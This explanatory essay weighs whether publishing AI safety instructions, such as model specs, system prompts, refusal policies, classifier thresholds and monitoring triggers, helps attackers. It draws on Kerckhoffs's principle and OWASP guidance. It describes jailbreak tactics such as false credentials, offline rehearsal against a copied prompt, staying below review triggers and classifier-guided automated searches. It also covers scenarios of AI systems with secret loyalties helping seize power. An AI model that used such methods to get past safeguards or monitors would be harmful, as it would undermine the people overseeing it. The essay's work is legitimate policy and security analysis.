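# Does publishing an AI system's safety instructions help attackers?

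## What AI safety instructions are and why people want them published

AI safety instructions are the written rules a developer gives an AI model about what to refuse, whose orders to follow and how to behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both publish some of these rules and keep others private. A system's instruction set consists of all such text, from broad statements of principle to the settings of the filters that screen conversations.

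Many people outside AI companies want more of these systems' safety instructions published. One reason is that a widely used AI system with secret instructions could work for its owner, or for a political faction, without its users noticing. The security objection is that publishing the instructions would help people who want to defeat the safeguards. Some therefore propose publishing them with sensitive passages blacked out. The strength of the objection depends largely on which instructions are published, because they serve different purposes.

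### The layers of an instruction set

The most general layer is the model spec, a document stating how a model should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, such as the prohibition on helping to create biological weapons, come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then those from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. The document also contains worked examples. In one from the first version, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and OpenAI marked a refusal as the wrong answer.

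Companies use model specs mainly during training. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, the people who rate sample answers for OpenAI judge them against its Model Spec, and some of its reasoning models learn to consult the text before answering. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training and to generate artificial training examples. OpenAI concedes, however, that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

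The system prompt is text, placed before every conversation, that tells the model its role, tools and rules. A developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a typical rule from the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which lets the model reproduce lyrics and poems first published before 1929 but requires it to rely on its own knowledge of the date, not the user's word. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, compared with running the model without a system prompt.

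Detailed refusal policies specify which requests within a topic an AI system should answer and which it should refuse. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains a short one on illegal drugs, under which Claude may describe overdose signs and dangerous interactions but declines to give dosing protocols. An internal policy might also cover harder cases, such as a nurse who asks about a dose. Developers can teach these distinctions in training or, as Anthropic did here, put them in the system prompt. Companies keep much of this detail private. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the public Model Spec does not cover "every internal policy distinction".

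The next category is the rules and thresholds of classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The rules define the categories of harm, and the threshold sets the score above which the classifier blocks a message. For example, a classifier might score each request from 0 to 1 for signs of weapons work and block everything above 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would stop more attackers but also block more harmless requests from chemistry students. A developer trains the classifier beforehand, but the threshold is applied during the conversation and outside the main model, so a user who gets the main model to comply still has to get past the classifier.

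Monitoring triggers, the most operational layer, are the conditions under which a company investigates an account or a model. For instance, a rule might send an account to a human reviewer after twenty blocked requests in a day. These triggers work across many conversations, often after the fact. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in June 2025 the company withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model within a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

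### Jailbreaks and the people who attempt them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its refusal rules forbid. The user may disguise the purpose of a request, break it into harmless-looking pieces or claim a permission they do not have. Developers write rules with such tactics in mind. For example, Claude's rule on song lyrics explicitly covers lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song.

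No single safeguard stops every attempt, so developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring. Even so, skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when testers allowed them ten attempts, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). That figure, from November 2025, is a poor guide to what an ordinary user can do and may not hold for the models of late 2026.

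Attackers differ in patience, money, and what they do when they succeed. A curious user tries once or twice to see what happens, then moves on. Willison did a harmless version of this. He read in Claude's published prompt that the model should decline to draw a blue hedgehog character for a birthday banner, made the same request, and got the prescribed refusal.

The persistent misuser wants the forbidden output, or the status that comes with getting it, and will spend evenings trying to get it. This person also shares working methods on forums, where curious users who would never have discovered them can copy them.

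A well-funded group, such as a criminal organisation or a state intelligence service, can hire specialists, open many accounts and automate its attempts. It has good reason to keep a successful method quiet, so the developer may not learn of the weakness for a long time. A published rule might save such a group some work, but the group could have paid for that work anyway. A curious user, however, may only make an attempt if the published rule saves them a few minutes.

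### Why hidden instructions worry people

OpenAI argues that a public spec lets people tell whether a surprising answer is a fault or intended behaviour, and the Future of Life Institute points out that undisclosed prompts make it hard for outside experts to verify safety claims. Neither reason would obviously outweigh serious harm to security, though the concern about power might.

A company can steer a model without the people who depend on it knowing. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that it may insert system messages into the traffic of developers who build on its models, and that these developers "may not be aware of the existence or contents" of these. It has also promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, but outsiders who can't see the messages have to take that promise on trust. Unauthorised changes to the prompts of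 xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025 showed that the risk is real, and xAI began publishing the prompts afterwards.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research nonprofit Forethought, extends this worry to coups. Anyone trying to seize a state has always needed soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse. Advanced AI could replace these people and remove that check. Forethought describes three dangers: AI systems could be openly loyal to the head of an institution, they could have secret loyalties that safety tests miss, or a few people could gain sole access to the most powerful systems. In one scenario, a chief executive replaces staff with obedient AI, then has those systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on until it reaches the military.

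Forethought recommends that developers write rules against assisting coups into their model specs, including a rule that AI systems doing research refuse to insert secret loyalties. It also recommends that independent groups test whether models follow the specs, and that auditors examine the models together with their training data and code. Developers, it says, should share information about their model specs, their models' capabilities and their own use of computing power. Forethought wants governments to require all this through procurement terms, regulation and legislation. Parts of the first recommendation already appear in public documents. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse instructions that serve an illegitimate grab for power, even when they come from Anthropic.

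Publishing a spec would help more against open loyalty than against secret loyalty. Forethought imagines military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which prevails. A reader of the published spec could spot that gap and object before the army deployed the robots. Nobody who plants a secret loyalty would record it in a public document, so in that case the spec is useful mainly to auditors, who can ask why a model departs from it. Readers of the public chatbot's spec would also learn nothing about a different model that the company runs only for its own research, and the chief executive's plot begins with such a model.

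Forethought says all of this depends on AI far more capable than the systems that existed when it published the report in April 2025. It argues that the protections have to be in place before such AI arrives, because a leader who already controls such AI could remove many of them.

### Who publishes what

The Future of Life Institute checked whether nine companies had published their model specs and system prompts, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table covers five of them. The entries for xAI, Google and Meta are the Institute's, while those for Anthropic and OpenAI also include later changes from the companies' own pages.

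| Company | Model spec | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Constitution, rewritten in January 2026 | One core version for the Claude apps |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, updated in August 2026 | None for ChatGPT |
| xAI | None | Grok prompts, last updated in December 2025 |
| Google | None | None |
| Meta | Promised, not yet published | None |

Anthropic has posted prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and keeps the older versions available. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats run on unpublished versions, and the prompts do not apply to customers who reach Claude through its programming interface. Willison adds that the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork are also missing. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a rule that he could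 not find in the published text, its reply described further blocks on tools and features that follow the core prompt. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic discloses.

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec but discloses much less about its prompts. Anyone may copy or adapt the spec, which OpenAI revised on 18 August 2026, partly to clarify how models should deal with teenagers. In January 2026, the company announced a change to the system prompt behind one ChatGPT personality and described the new tone without giving the wording. Its coding agent, Codex, is a partial exception, since Willison was able to quote the agent's base instructions in April 2026.

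OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the section on refusals as covering every reason its models should decline a request. The company's later remark about internal policy distinctions is consistent with this, because OpenAI publishes its reasons for refusing but withholds some of the detail about where it draws each line.

xAI describes its public collection as the prompts for the Grok assistant and for the Grok account on X. An outdated collection can mislead, however. In July 2025 Willison noticed that a line which xAI had blamed for a malfunction did not appear in the published history, and he criticised the company for updating the files by hand. In April 2026 he called Anthropic the only major laboratory that publishes the prompts of its chat products. That conflicts with the credit that the Institute gives xAI, perhaps because the Grok files had not changed for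 months.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) found in November 2025 that Google disclosed no system prompts, and found no change in June 2026. Meta has committed to a model spec that covers honesty, refusals and acceptance of shutdown, and to publishing test results on how well its models follow it.

Regulators may see more than the public does. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories agree to tell the EU's AI Office how they intend a model to behave, which topics it should refuse and what its system prompt contains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Google has therefore agreed to give officials information that it does not give its users. Reporting to officials gives attackers nothing, but it only partly addresses Forethought's concern, because Forethought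 counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

### The security objection

The security objection is that publishing an instruction set would let some attackers obtain forbidden help more often or more easily than if the developer kept the same instructions secret. This is a claim about cause and effect, and evidence can support or undermine it separately for each layer.

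Companies also have reasons to withhold text that are unrelated to attackers. One is trade secrecy. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of some models partly "for competitive reasons", and a carefully tuned prompt could be worth copying too. Another is embarrassment. Claude's long rule on song lyrics appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. A company might well not want critics or opposing lawyers to notice such timing, but the model is no easier to jailbreak if they do.

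## The case for secrecy: how published rules could help an attacker

People who raise the security objection can agree that developers should build the strongest safeguards they know how to build, and still argue that keeping the details private makes an attack even harder. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept this in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, although they argue for more transparency in AI. They write that if a company puts the best available protections into a system and doesn't explain how it works, attackers may well find weaknesses harder to locate because they first have to work out how the system operates. They object to companies that treat hiding as the main protection.

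The time and effort an attack takes matter because developers do not expect to stop every attack. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers protections against people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and its goal is to put "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to harm. Anthropic expects that someone without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. That person would probably need a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most questions in a field, and the time spent looking for one delays any harm. On this view, publishing a rule that saves the attacker ten hours does damage even if the attacker would have succeeded eventually, and more damage if the developer then struggles to repair the model.

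### Finding where the line runs

An attacker who has not read the rules has to find out by trial and error which requests the model refuses. This takes time, and blocked requests can attract attention. Suppose twenty blocked requests in a day trigger a review. If reading the refusal policy lets an attacker find the limit after ten failures instead of thirty, the attacker can avoid that review.

Anthropic has measured how long a search can take. In a public challenge, it asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by classifiers. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each. An automatic grader scored their answers, which is help a real attacker would lack. Even with this feedback, the sixth question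 took at least 40 rounds, and the last took at least three hours for people who had already solved the other seven.

These figures support the claim that attacks take a lot of work, but they don't show how much of that work a published rule would save. The participants had the forbidden questions from the start, so they spent those hours looking for an approach that passed the classifiers and still produced a detailed answer, not learning which subject was off limits. They would have learned nothing new from a line in a model spec against helping with chemical weapons, but the classifiers' detailed definitions of harm might have saved them some work. The challenge also used earlier classifiers, and Anthropic cautioned that the ones it later deployed might be less robust.

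Anthropic pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, which gives a rough price for the work of finding one. If a skilled person needs 50 hours, that comes to as much as $520 an hour. At that rate, a document that saved ten hours would be worth about $5,200 to an attacker, which is a lot for someone working alone in their spare time but very little for an intelligence service.

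Attackers can also automate the search. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, discusses a technique from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The technique revises a prompt repeatedly, using whether the classifier flags each version as a guide. It can find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. This result shows that information about what the classifier flags helps an attacker, as the security objection requires, but also that an attacker can get such information from the product without reading any rules.

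### Knowing what to pretend

Refusal policies contain exceptions because a flat ban would block legitimate requests from nurses, novelists and researchers. An attacker who reads the exceptions learns what to claim. If a policy allowed detailed answers about overdoses for emergency doctors, for example, an attacker could simply claim to be one. The model would struggle to check because, as OpenAI acknowledges, an assistant has only the current interaction to go on and rarely knows the user's full situation or intentions.

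However, an attacker could guess most of these stories, such as being a doctor or writing a thriller, without seeing the policy. Publication would help more where an exception depends on something an outsider would not think to mention, such as a particular qualification or stated purpose.

Developers can also decide outside the conversation who gets an exception. Anthropic lets some customers use its models without the classifiers' restrictions, but its staff first examine each customer's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. xAI (2025) says in its safety framework that it may let its models answer dangerous requests from users it has vetted. Someone who reads about such an exemption still has to deceive the people doing the vetting or steal an approved customer's credentials, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked credentials. xAI's framework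 also allows answers that contain only information anyone could readily find online. That exception depends on a judgement about the request, with no check on the person, so knowing about it is more useful to an attacker.

### Rehearsing in private

Attempts to attack a live service leave records. With a published system prompt, an attacker could imitate the service on their own computer and practise there, where the developer cannot monitor them. They would then try only their most promising methods on the real service, and the developer would see a handful of attempts instead of hundreds. The attacker needs the prompt's exact wording for this, because small differences in a prompt can change how a model responds.

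An attacker who used the published prompt to imitate Claude and practise attacks would have an incomplete copy. Anthropic does not release Claude for people to run on their own machines, so the attacker would have to practise on a different model, which may refuse different things. They could instead run the prompt on Claude through Anthropic's API, but Anthropic can monitor that traffic. The imitation would also lack the company's classifiers, so a method that worked in testing could still fail against them. If Anthropic published the classifiers' rules too, an attacker could build a rough substitute and test more realistically.

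Anthropic lists the related danger that someone might get sustained help with a weapon by transferring a universal jailbreak that is not publicly known, though it considers this unlikely given its safeguards. This supports the rehearsal argument only indirectly, because a jailbreak can pass from one person or system to another whether or not anyone has published a prompt.

### Seeing what is not watched

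A list of what a company monitors also shows what it does not monitor. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, warns that a list of monitoring metrics could help attackers undermine safety filters. He still wants developers to publish their model specs, disclose their system prompts, and report regularly on how well their models follow the specs. He also suggests that they describe the metrics they track after release, but he calls doing this without helping attackers "an open challenge".

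A threshold on the list is more dangerous to publish if attackers can tell how close they are to it. If they know that a review starts at twenty blocked requests, they can count their own and stop at nineteen. Knowing that a classifier blocks every message scoring above 0.8 is of little use without a copy of the classifier, because they can't see the scores.

Companies already admit to some gaps. Anthropic states that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a small amount of help from a model, and against approaches to these weapons that it did not focus on. xAI names the stages of biological and chemical weapons work that its filters cover, and said in December 2025 that it was still working on a similar list for cyberattacks. Its published target is for its models to answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions in an internal test. From these broad admissions,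 a reader learns that a gap exists but not which request would get through it. A list of metrics and triggers would be much closer to a usable guide for an attacker.

### Gaming a known measure

Several of these mechanisms rest on a more general argument, which Hall and colleagues take from economics. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Once people know that an organisation uses a metric to make important decisions, they adjust their behaviour to suit it, and the metric becomes less informative. Hall and colleagues concede that disclosing an AI system's metrics can make them easier to game.

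The argument applies to safeguards because a developer cannot observe whether a person means harm. The developer has to rely on signs such as the topic, the wording, the user's stated job and the number of recent refusals. These signs work as long as people who mean harm tend to show them. Attackers who know the signs can stop showing them without changing their goals, and a classifier that relies on those signs will then catch fewer attackers, even if nobody has found a bug in it.

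Much of the case for openness draws on computer security, where researchers have long held that publishing a design improves protection because outsiders find flaws and engineers fix them. A measure that fails because people know about it does not fit that pattern well. Engineers can replace it, but if they publish the replacement, attackers can adapt to that too. Hall and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, security research has no good analogue for a system that becomes inherently less useful once its full details are public. This concession carries extra weight because they favor openness themselves. If they are right, advocates of openness cannot simply cite the security field's experience and need a separate argument for publishing a list of metrics.

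This concession is narrow, because Hall and colleagues are thinking mainly of the metrics that developers optimise their systems for, although they note that guardrails added later also involve metrics. They do not measure how much gaming follows disclosure. They also argue that publishing metrics has important benefits, since anyone who studies a system without its metrics will probably misunderstand how it works. For instance, researchers who want to know whether a model is biased need to know what its developer rewarded.

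Goodhart's law also applies only where someone can satisfy the measure without meeting the goal. A rule against helping to create biological weapons states the goal itself, so a model that follows it cannot give an attacker that help. A rule to block messages with certain features only approximates the goal, and an attacker can avoid those features. Detailed refusal policies fall between the two. "Give dosing advice only to clinicians" is a sensible goal, but in an ordinary chat the model can only go by whether users say they are clinicians.

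### The reasons developers give

Some developers say they withhold information for security. Anthropic redacted its published safeguards report, saying that the internal version contains "information that could enable threat actors", along with proprietary material and unfinished analyses. xAI reserves the right to redact what it publishes "to protect public safety, national security, and our intellectual property", but says it may give full versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies. Chan similarly expects companies to redact public documents more heavily than those they send to government clients.

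Both companies give security and commercial reasons in the same sentence, so a reader cannot tell which reason explains a given omission. Their statements are about documents on risk and safeguards, not model specs or system prompts, and Anthropic and xAI have each published system prompts. OpenAI does not cite security when it explains why its Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. It says it wants to make the most important decisions understandable, which would be harder in a document that captured every detail.

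The most explicit security argument came from Anthropic in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard. The company was worried that the model would speed up other developers' work on the most advanced language models. Fable 5 still answered requests for help building such models, but Anthropic reduced the quality of the answers without telling the user. It disclosed this policy in the model's system card, a long document of safety information, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. When questions about cybersecurity or biology triggered its other safeguards, the service visibly switched users to a weaker model. Critics of the hidden safeguard told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what a person asks or make clear that it won't.

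Anthropic reversed the policy within days. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time. Hidden safeguards could be aimed more narrowly, which allowed a quick release with few false alarms. But Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* sets out the reasoning more fully, as a charitable reconstruction of Anthropic's position. An automated attack needs a clear signal of success or failure. A visible block supplies one, while an answer that is slightly worse than it should be gives the attacker almost no signal. The essay also raises the awkward question of why Anthropic did not hide its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the danger seems greater. One reader replied, without evidence,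 that a determined state would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, also without evidence, because someone who had never seen the model's full-strength answers would have nothing to compare them with.

Anthropic disclosed the rule's existence in the system card but hid when the rule was applied, so the episode is better evidence about concealing enforcement than about concealing instructions. Anthropic's explanation also suggests that secrecy was partly a substitute for robustness, since it let the company release the model before building a safeguard that could withstand probing. Hall and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy in this way. Giving up the secrecy also had a drawback. After the change, one commenter on the essay reported being switched to the weaker model while checking the mathematics in a published paper.

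### Which text an attacker would need

The mechanisms depend on different parts of the instruction set, and some of them hardly depend on publication at all.

| What the attacker gains | What the attacker would need to read |
|---|---|
| Fewer attempts to find the line | The general rule for the rough position; detailed policies or classifier definitions for the exact one |
| A story that fits an exception | A general description of the exception |
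| Rehearsal out of the developer's sight | The exact system prompt, and preferably the classifier rules |
| Knowledge of what goes unwatched | Monitoring metrics and triggers |

Withholding the exact wording achieves little when a general description is enough for an attacker. A company that published only a summary of its exceptions would still tell attackers whom to impersonate. To prevent this, it would have to conceal that the exceptions exist, and then the nurses and researchers who qualify would not know to explain who they are. The rough line between what the system will and won't do is also hard to hide, because ordinary users run into it every day. OpenAI even chooses many of the worked examples in its Model Spec because they lie near an important decision boundary.

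Rehearsal is the only mechanism that depends on a system prompt's exact wording, so it is the best security reason to withhold the prompt while publishing the principles behind it. The strength of that reason depends on how much an attacker can learn from an imperfect copy of the prompt, and on whether attacks succeed more often in tests when the attacker knows the instructions.

Monitoring metrics and triggers concern detection, and a person can know exactly how a model should behave without knowing any of them. OpenAI already treats monitoring and enforcement as separate from its Model Spec. Chan's warning covers only the processes by which a company checks and enforces its rules, so it is consistent with his call for the rules themselves to be public. Details of detection would also be most useful to the attackers Anthropic fears most. A curious user who gives up after two tries has no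 reason to care what triggers a review, but someone who needs a model's help for weeks has to avoid triggering one the whole time.

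## The case for openness: Kerckhoffs's principle applied to AI instructions

Kerckhoffs's principle is a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A key is a small secret, such as a password, that its owner can easily replace if it leaks. Advocates of publishing AI instructions rely on this principle, but whether it supports them depends on the reasons behind it.

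### From army codebooks to open design

In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, published the article *La cryptographie militaire*. He argued that the French army was wrong to use a code dictionary, a book that replaces words and phrases with numbers or groups of letters, and he listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system, meaning its tables, dictionaries and machines, must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs still expected armies to keep the key secret.

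Kerckhoffs's argument starts from the fact that an army's cipher has to serve many commanders for years, unlike a private code between two friends. Even a loyal officer may lose his codebook in battle. The army can reduce that risk only by giving the book to fewer people, and Kerckhoffs complained that this more or less restricted secret messages to the commanders-in-chief.

After a capture, the army also has to write, print and deliver a new book, whereas a key may be a single word and is easy to change. Because the design will probably leak and is hard to replace, an army should concentrate its secrecy on the key. Kerckhoffs urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

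Some officers thought a weak cipher would do, because orders lose their value within hours and the army can always switch to a new key. Kerckhoffs replied that an enemy who breaks one message can instantly read every other message in the same key, and that nobody should count on being able to change keys during a long campaign.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the idea a mathematical form in 1949. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, treats a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key. Key *i* turns a message *M* into a coded message *E*:

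*E* = *T*ᵢ*M*

In a cipher that moves every letter *i* places along the alphabet, *i* is the key, so key 3 turns A into D. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family of transformations and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender picked. With the shift cipher, the enemy has only 25 keys to try. But a large number of keys does not make up for a poor design. A cipher that can swap each letter for any other has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet Shannon calculated that roughly 30 letters of encrypted English usually leave only one plausible solution.

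Shannon gave two answers to people who found it unrealistic to assume that the enemy knows the system. First, if the enemy doesn't know which of three types of cipher the sender uses, the choice of type can count as part of the key. If each type has about the same number of keys, this only triples the possibilities. Second, he argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because designers must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually.

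In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, making open design one of eight principles for protecting stored information (reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). They wrote that a protection mechanism should depend on who holds the keys or passwords, not on the ignorance of attackers. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering it, and sceptical users can check that it suits their purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

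An AI company's instructions are more like the codebook than the key, because they are widely shared and hard to replace. The staff who write them, the people who rate sample answers and the model itself may all need the text, and changing a rule the model learned in training requires more training. Sceptical users who worry about hidden loyalties also have a reason to see the design that does not depend on trusting the owner.

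### Secrecy as an extra hurdle

The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) defines the principle as the requirement that security lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers consider everything else public knowledge. This does not oblige anyone to publish, so a company can build a system to that standard and still keep the design private.

Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the computer scientist Steven Bellovin on why a company might keep a design secret. A former official at the US National Security Agency's computer security centre told him that staff there assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. Once designers have planned for that, Bellovin sees nothing wrong with secrecy as an extra obstacle for attackers, and he warns only against relying on it. For example, the British codebreakers who attacked Germany's Enigma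 machine were hindered partly because they did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors.

Saltzer and Schroeder noted a similar dissent in a footnote. People used to military security generally accepted that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but some still wanted to hide the design because they thought this made break-ins harder and, above all, more likely to be detected. The dissenters' argument applies well to monitoring triggers.

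A supporter of secrecy can therefore accept Kerckhoffs's principle in full. The two sides disagree about how much harder secrecy makes an attack, and how much outside scrutiny a company loses by keeping its instructions secret.

### Three parallels between security and AI

Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a well-built design can slow attackers down, but they give two reasons for not relying on it. First, it creates a false sense of security, because any flaw is still there for someone to find. Second, secrecy weakens designs over time. When researchers publish a flaw and ways to fix it, they push the designer to repair the system and teach other designers what to avoid.

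The second reason rests mainly on security professionals' experience. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that much of the field's approach is passed on through folklore and institutional memory, with few written records. Security researchers reached their consensus despite heavy pressure from industry, which gives it some weight. But the consensus is about software, so an AI company cannot infer from it whether publication would make its refusal rules safer, or by how much.

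Hall and colleagues then draw three parallels with AI. One concerns threat models, in which security engineers write down what a system protects, against whom and under what conditions, and what it does not protect. They find that AI researchers have made more progress on stating what their systems guarantee than what they don't. They want a description complete enough that anyone who thinks of a threat can look up whether the system protects against it.

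From such a description of an instruction set, a hospital might learn that the rule on drug doses relies on users' unverified claims to be nurses. Impostors would learn the same thing, so the parallel is open to the security objection. But impostors could easily guess this gap, and in such cases the hospital's need to know matters more.

Another parallel is the "many eyes" theory that people find faults sooner when more of them examine a system. NIST, the US standards agency, runs competitions in which designers must publish full descriptions of their candidate ciphers for others to test. Companies then use the approved ciphers in products whose wider design remains secret. This is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that a company can open one layer of a system to scrutiny without opening them all.

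Having more readers does not guarantee that more flaws will be fixed. Hall and colleagues cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix faults promptly. They add that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the research needed to find flaws, and that some researchers have had to redact their findings. A company that published its rules but kept such terms would benefit less from openness.

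The remaining parallel Hall and colleagues draw is public trust. Most people cannot judge an encryption method, and most would never read a model spec, but they still depend on these technologies. Someone subject to a police or welfare algorithm may be unable to opt out. In other fields, they note, the public relies on indirect checks, such as certification in civil engineering and extensive testing in medicine. They think AI needs similar mechanisms, possibly through regulation, because companies have little incentive for transparency and users rarely demand it.

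Even if hardly anyone read the published instructions, a few competent readers could protect everyone else. But a certifier could also work from a confidential copy, so the parallel supports independent inspection more directly than publication. Publication matters more when people have reason to distrust the inspector, as in Forethought's scenarios where a head of state uses AI to seize power.

Hall and colleagues illustrate this with the history of anonymised data. Organisations once published census records, viewing histories and other personal data, believing that nobody could identify the individuals. Specialists voiced doubts, but practice changed only after researchers publicly identified people in such datasets. The research also led to differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning about how much a dataset reveals. The example supports publishing attacks, but it also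 shows a risk of publishing in general, because the organisations could not take the data back.

Hall and colleagues acknowledge differences between AI and computer security. Besides conceding that metrics may lose value once people know them, they mention a question from Sam Marks, an AI researcher, about whether biosecurity is a better comparison for AI. His reason is that flaws are hard to fix in both AI and biosecurity. If he is right, openness is less appealing for AI than for software, where a company can usually fix a flaw after it is disclosed.

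### OWASP's advice on system prompts

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, applies similar reasoning to products that companies build on language models. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) tells developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords and database details out of it. OWASP expects attackers to work out many of the prompt's restrictions even if they never see it, by using the product and watching how it responds.

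Yet OWASP lists exposed rules and filtering criteria among its examples of risk. In one example, a bank chatbot's prompt sets a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a total loan limit of $10,000. OWASP warns that attackers who learn these figures could get around the limits. That would be possible only if the bank relied on the chatbot to enforce them. If the payment software rejected every transfer above $5,000, an attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing the limit, which the bank might well publish on its website.

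In another example, a prompt forbids the model to run code. An attacker extracts the prompt, then overrides it with a prompt injection, which is text that the model mistakes for instructions. Knowing the rule may help the attacker plan, but the serious mistake was relying on one sentence in a prompt to prevent strangers from running code.

OWASP recommends moving critical controls out of the model and into predictable, auditable software. If a product uses several AI agents, each should have only the access it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar recommendation in 1975, writing that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized. A developer who follows this advice can publish the prompt with little risk to those controls.

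The advice works best for permissions, because a program can compare a transfer with a limit or look up whether a user is an administrator. Refusal rules are harder to enforce this way, because a program can't look up whether a chemistry question comes from a student or a poisoner. OWASP also recommends external systems for detecting harmful content, but in practice these are often classifiers, which make mistakes too. For refusal rules, an external control adds another barrier, but none of the barriers is certain to work.

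### The missing key

Kerckhoffs's principle fits AI least well in its reliance on a secret key. A cipher has a key, and its designers can publish the method because they have good grounds for trusting that hiding the key is enough. Shannon proved that a cipher can have perfect secrecy, meaning that an enemy who intercepts a message learns nothing new about its content, if there are as many keys as possible messages. Most everyday ciphers have no such proof, but specialists have spent years trying to break them.

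A refusal rule has no secret key. A ban on helping to make biological weapons, for example, is the same for every user in every conversation. In Shannon's terms, this is a system with only one key, and he pointed out that such a system has no secrecy because anyone who knows the method knows everything. Developers also cannot prove that a model will always obey the rule, as OpenAI admits of its own Model Spec.

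The comparison with a one-key cipher has limits, though, because a cipher conceals a message, while a refusal rule is supposed to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Someone who has read the rule still has to get the model to break it, which someone who has never seen the rule may manage by trial and error.

AI safety instructions have no equivalent of a cipher's secret key, which weakens the arguments for both publishing and hiding them. A cryptographer can publish a good cipher and be confident that it remains secure, because the key is still secret. An AI developer who publishes a refusal rule has no such assurance, because if the text makes attacks slightly easier, no remaining secret offsets that. But hiding the rule does not protect a system as well as hiding a key does, since an attacker who lacks the rule may only be slower, while an enemy who lacks the key cannot break a good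 cipher.

Kerckhoffs's practical argument still holds despite this difficulty. He made it decades before Shannon's proof, and he thought a mathematically unbreakable cipher was impossible under his own requirements, so he asked only for one that nobody could break in practice. He argued against secret designs because many people hold them and someone is likely to lose them. That is a good reason for AI companies not to depend on hiding a widely shared text. Publishing the text may still do harm, and only evidence about real attacks can show how much.

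### What could serve as a key

Some AI safeguards already use login credentials as real keys. A company that gives vetted customers a less restricted model can publish its vetting rules and keep only the credentials secret. Most people who use a public chatbot have no such credential, so the company needs other small secrets to protect it.

One candidate for the key is a held-out test, a set of private questions the developer uses to check whether a model follows its rules, like an exam with a public syllabus and secret questions. If the questions leak, the developer can write new ones, and the leak does not change how the live model behaves. However, a held-out test only measures a safeguard, so someone attacking the live service does not need to know the questions.

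A classifier's threshold is closer to the live service, and a developer can change it quickly. But it makes a weak key because few settings are sensible. If only thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 block enough attacks without blocking too many students, a developer working in steps of 0.01 has 21 values to choose from, fewer than the 25 keys of the shift cipher. An attacker may not even need the number, since they can reword a message until it gets through.

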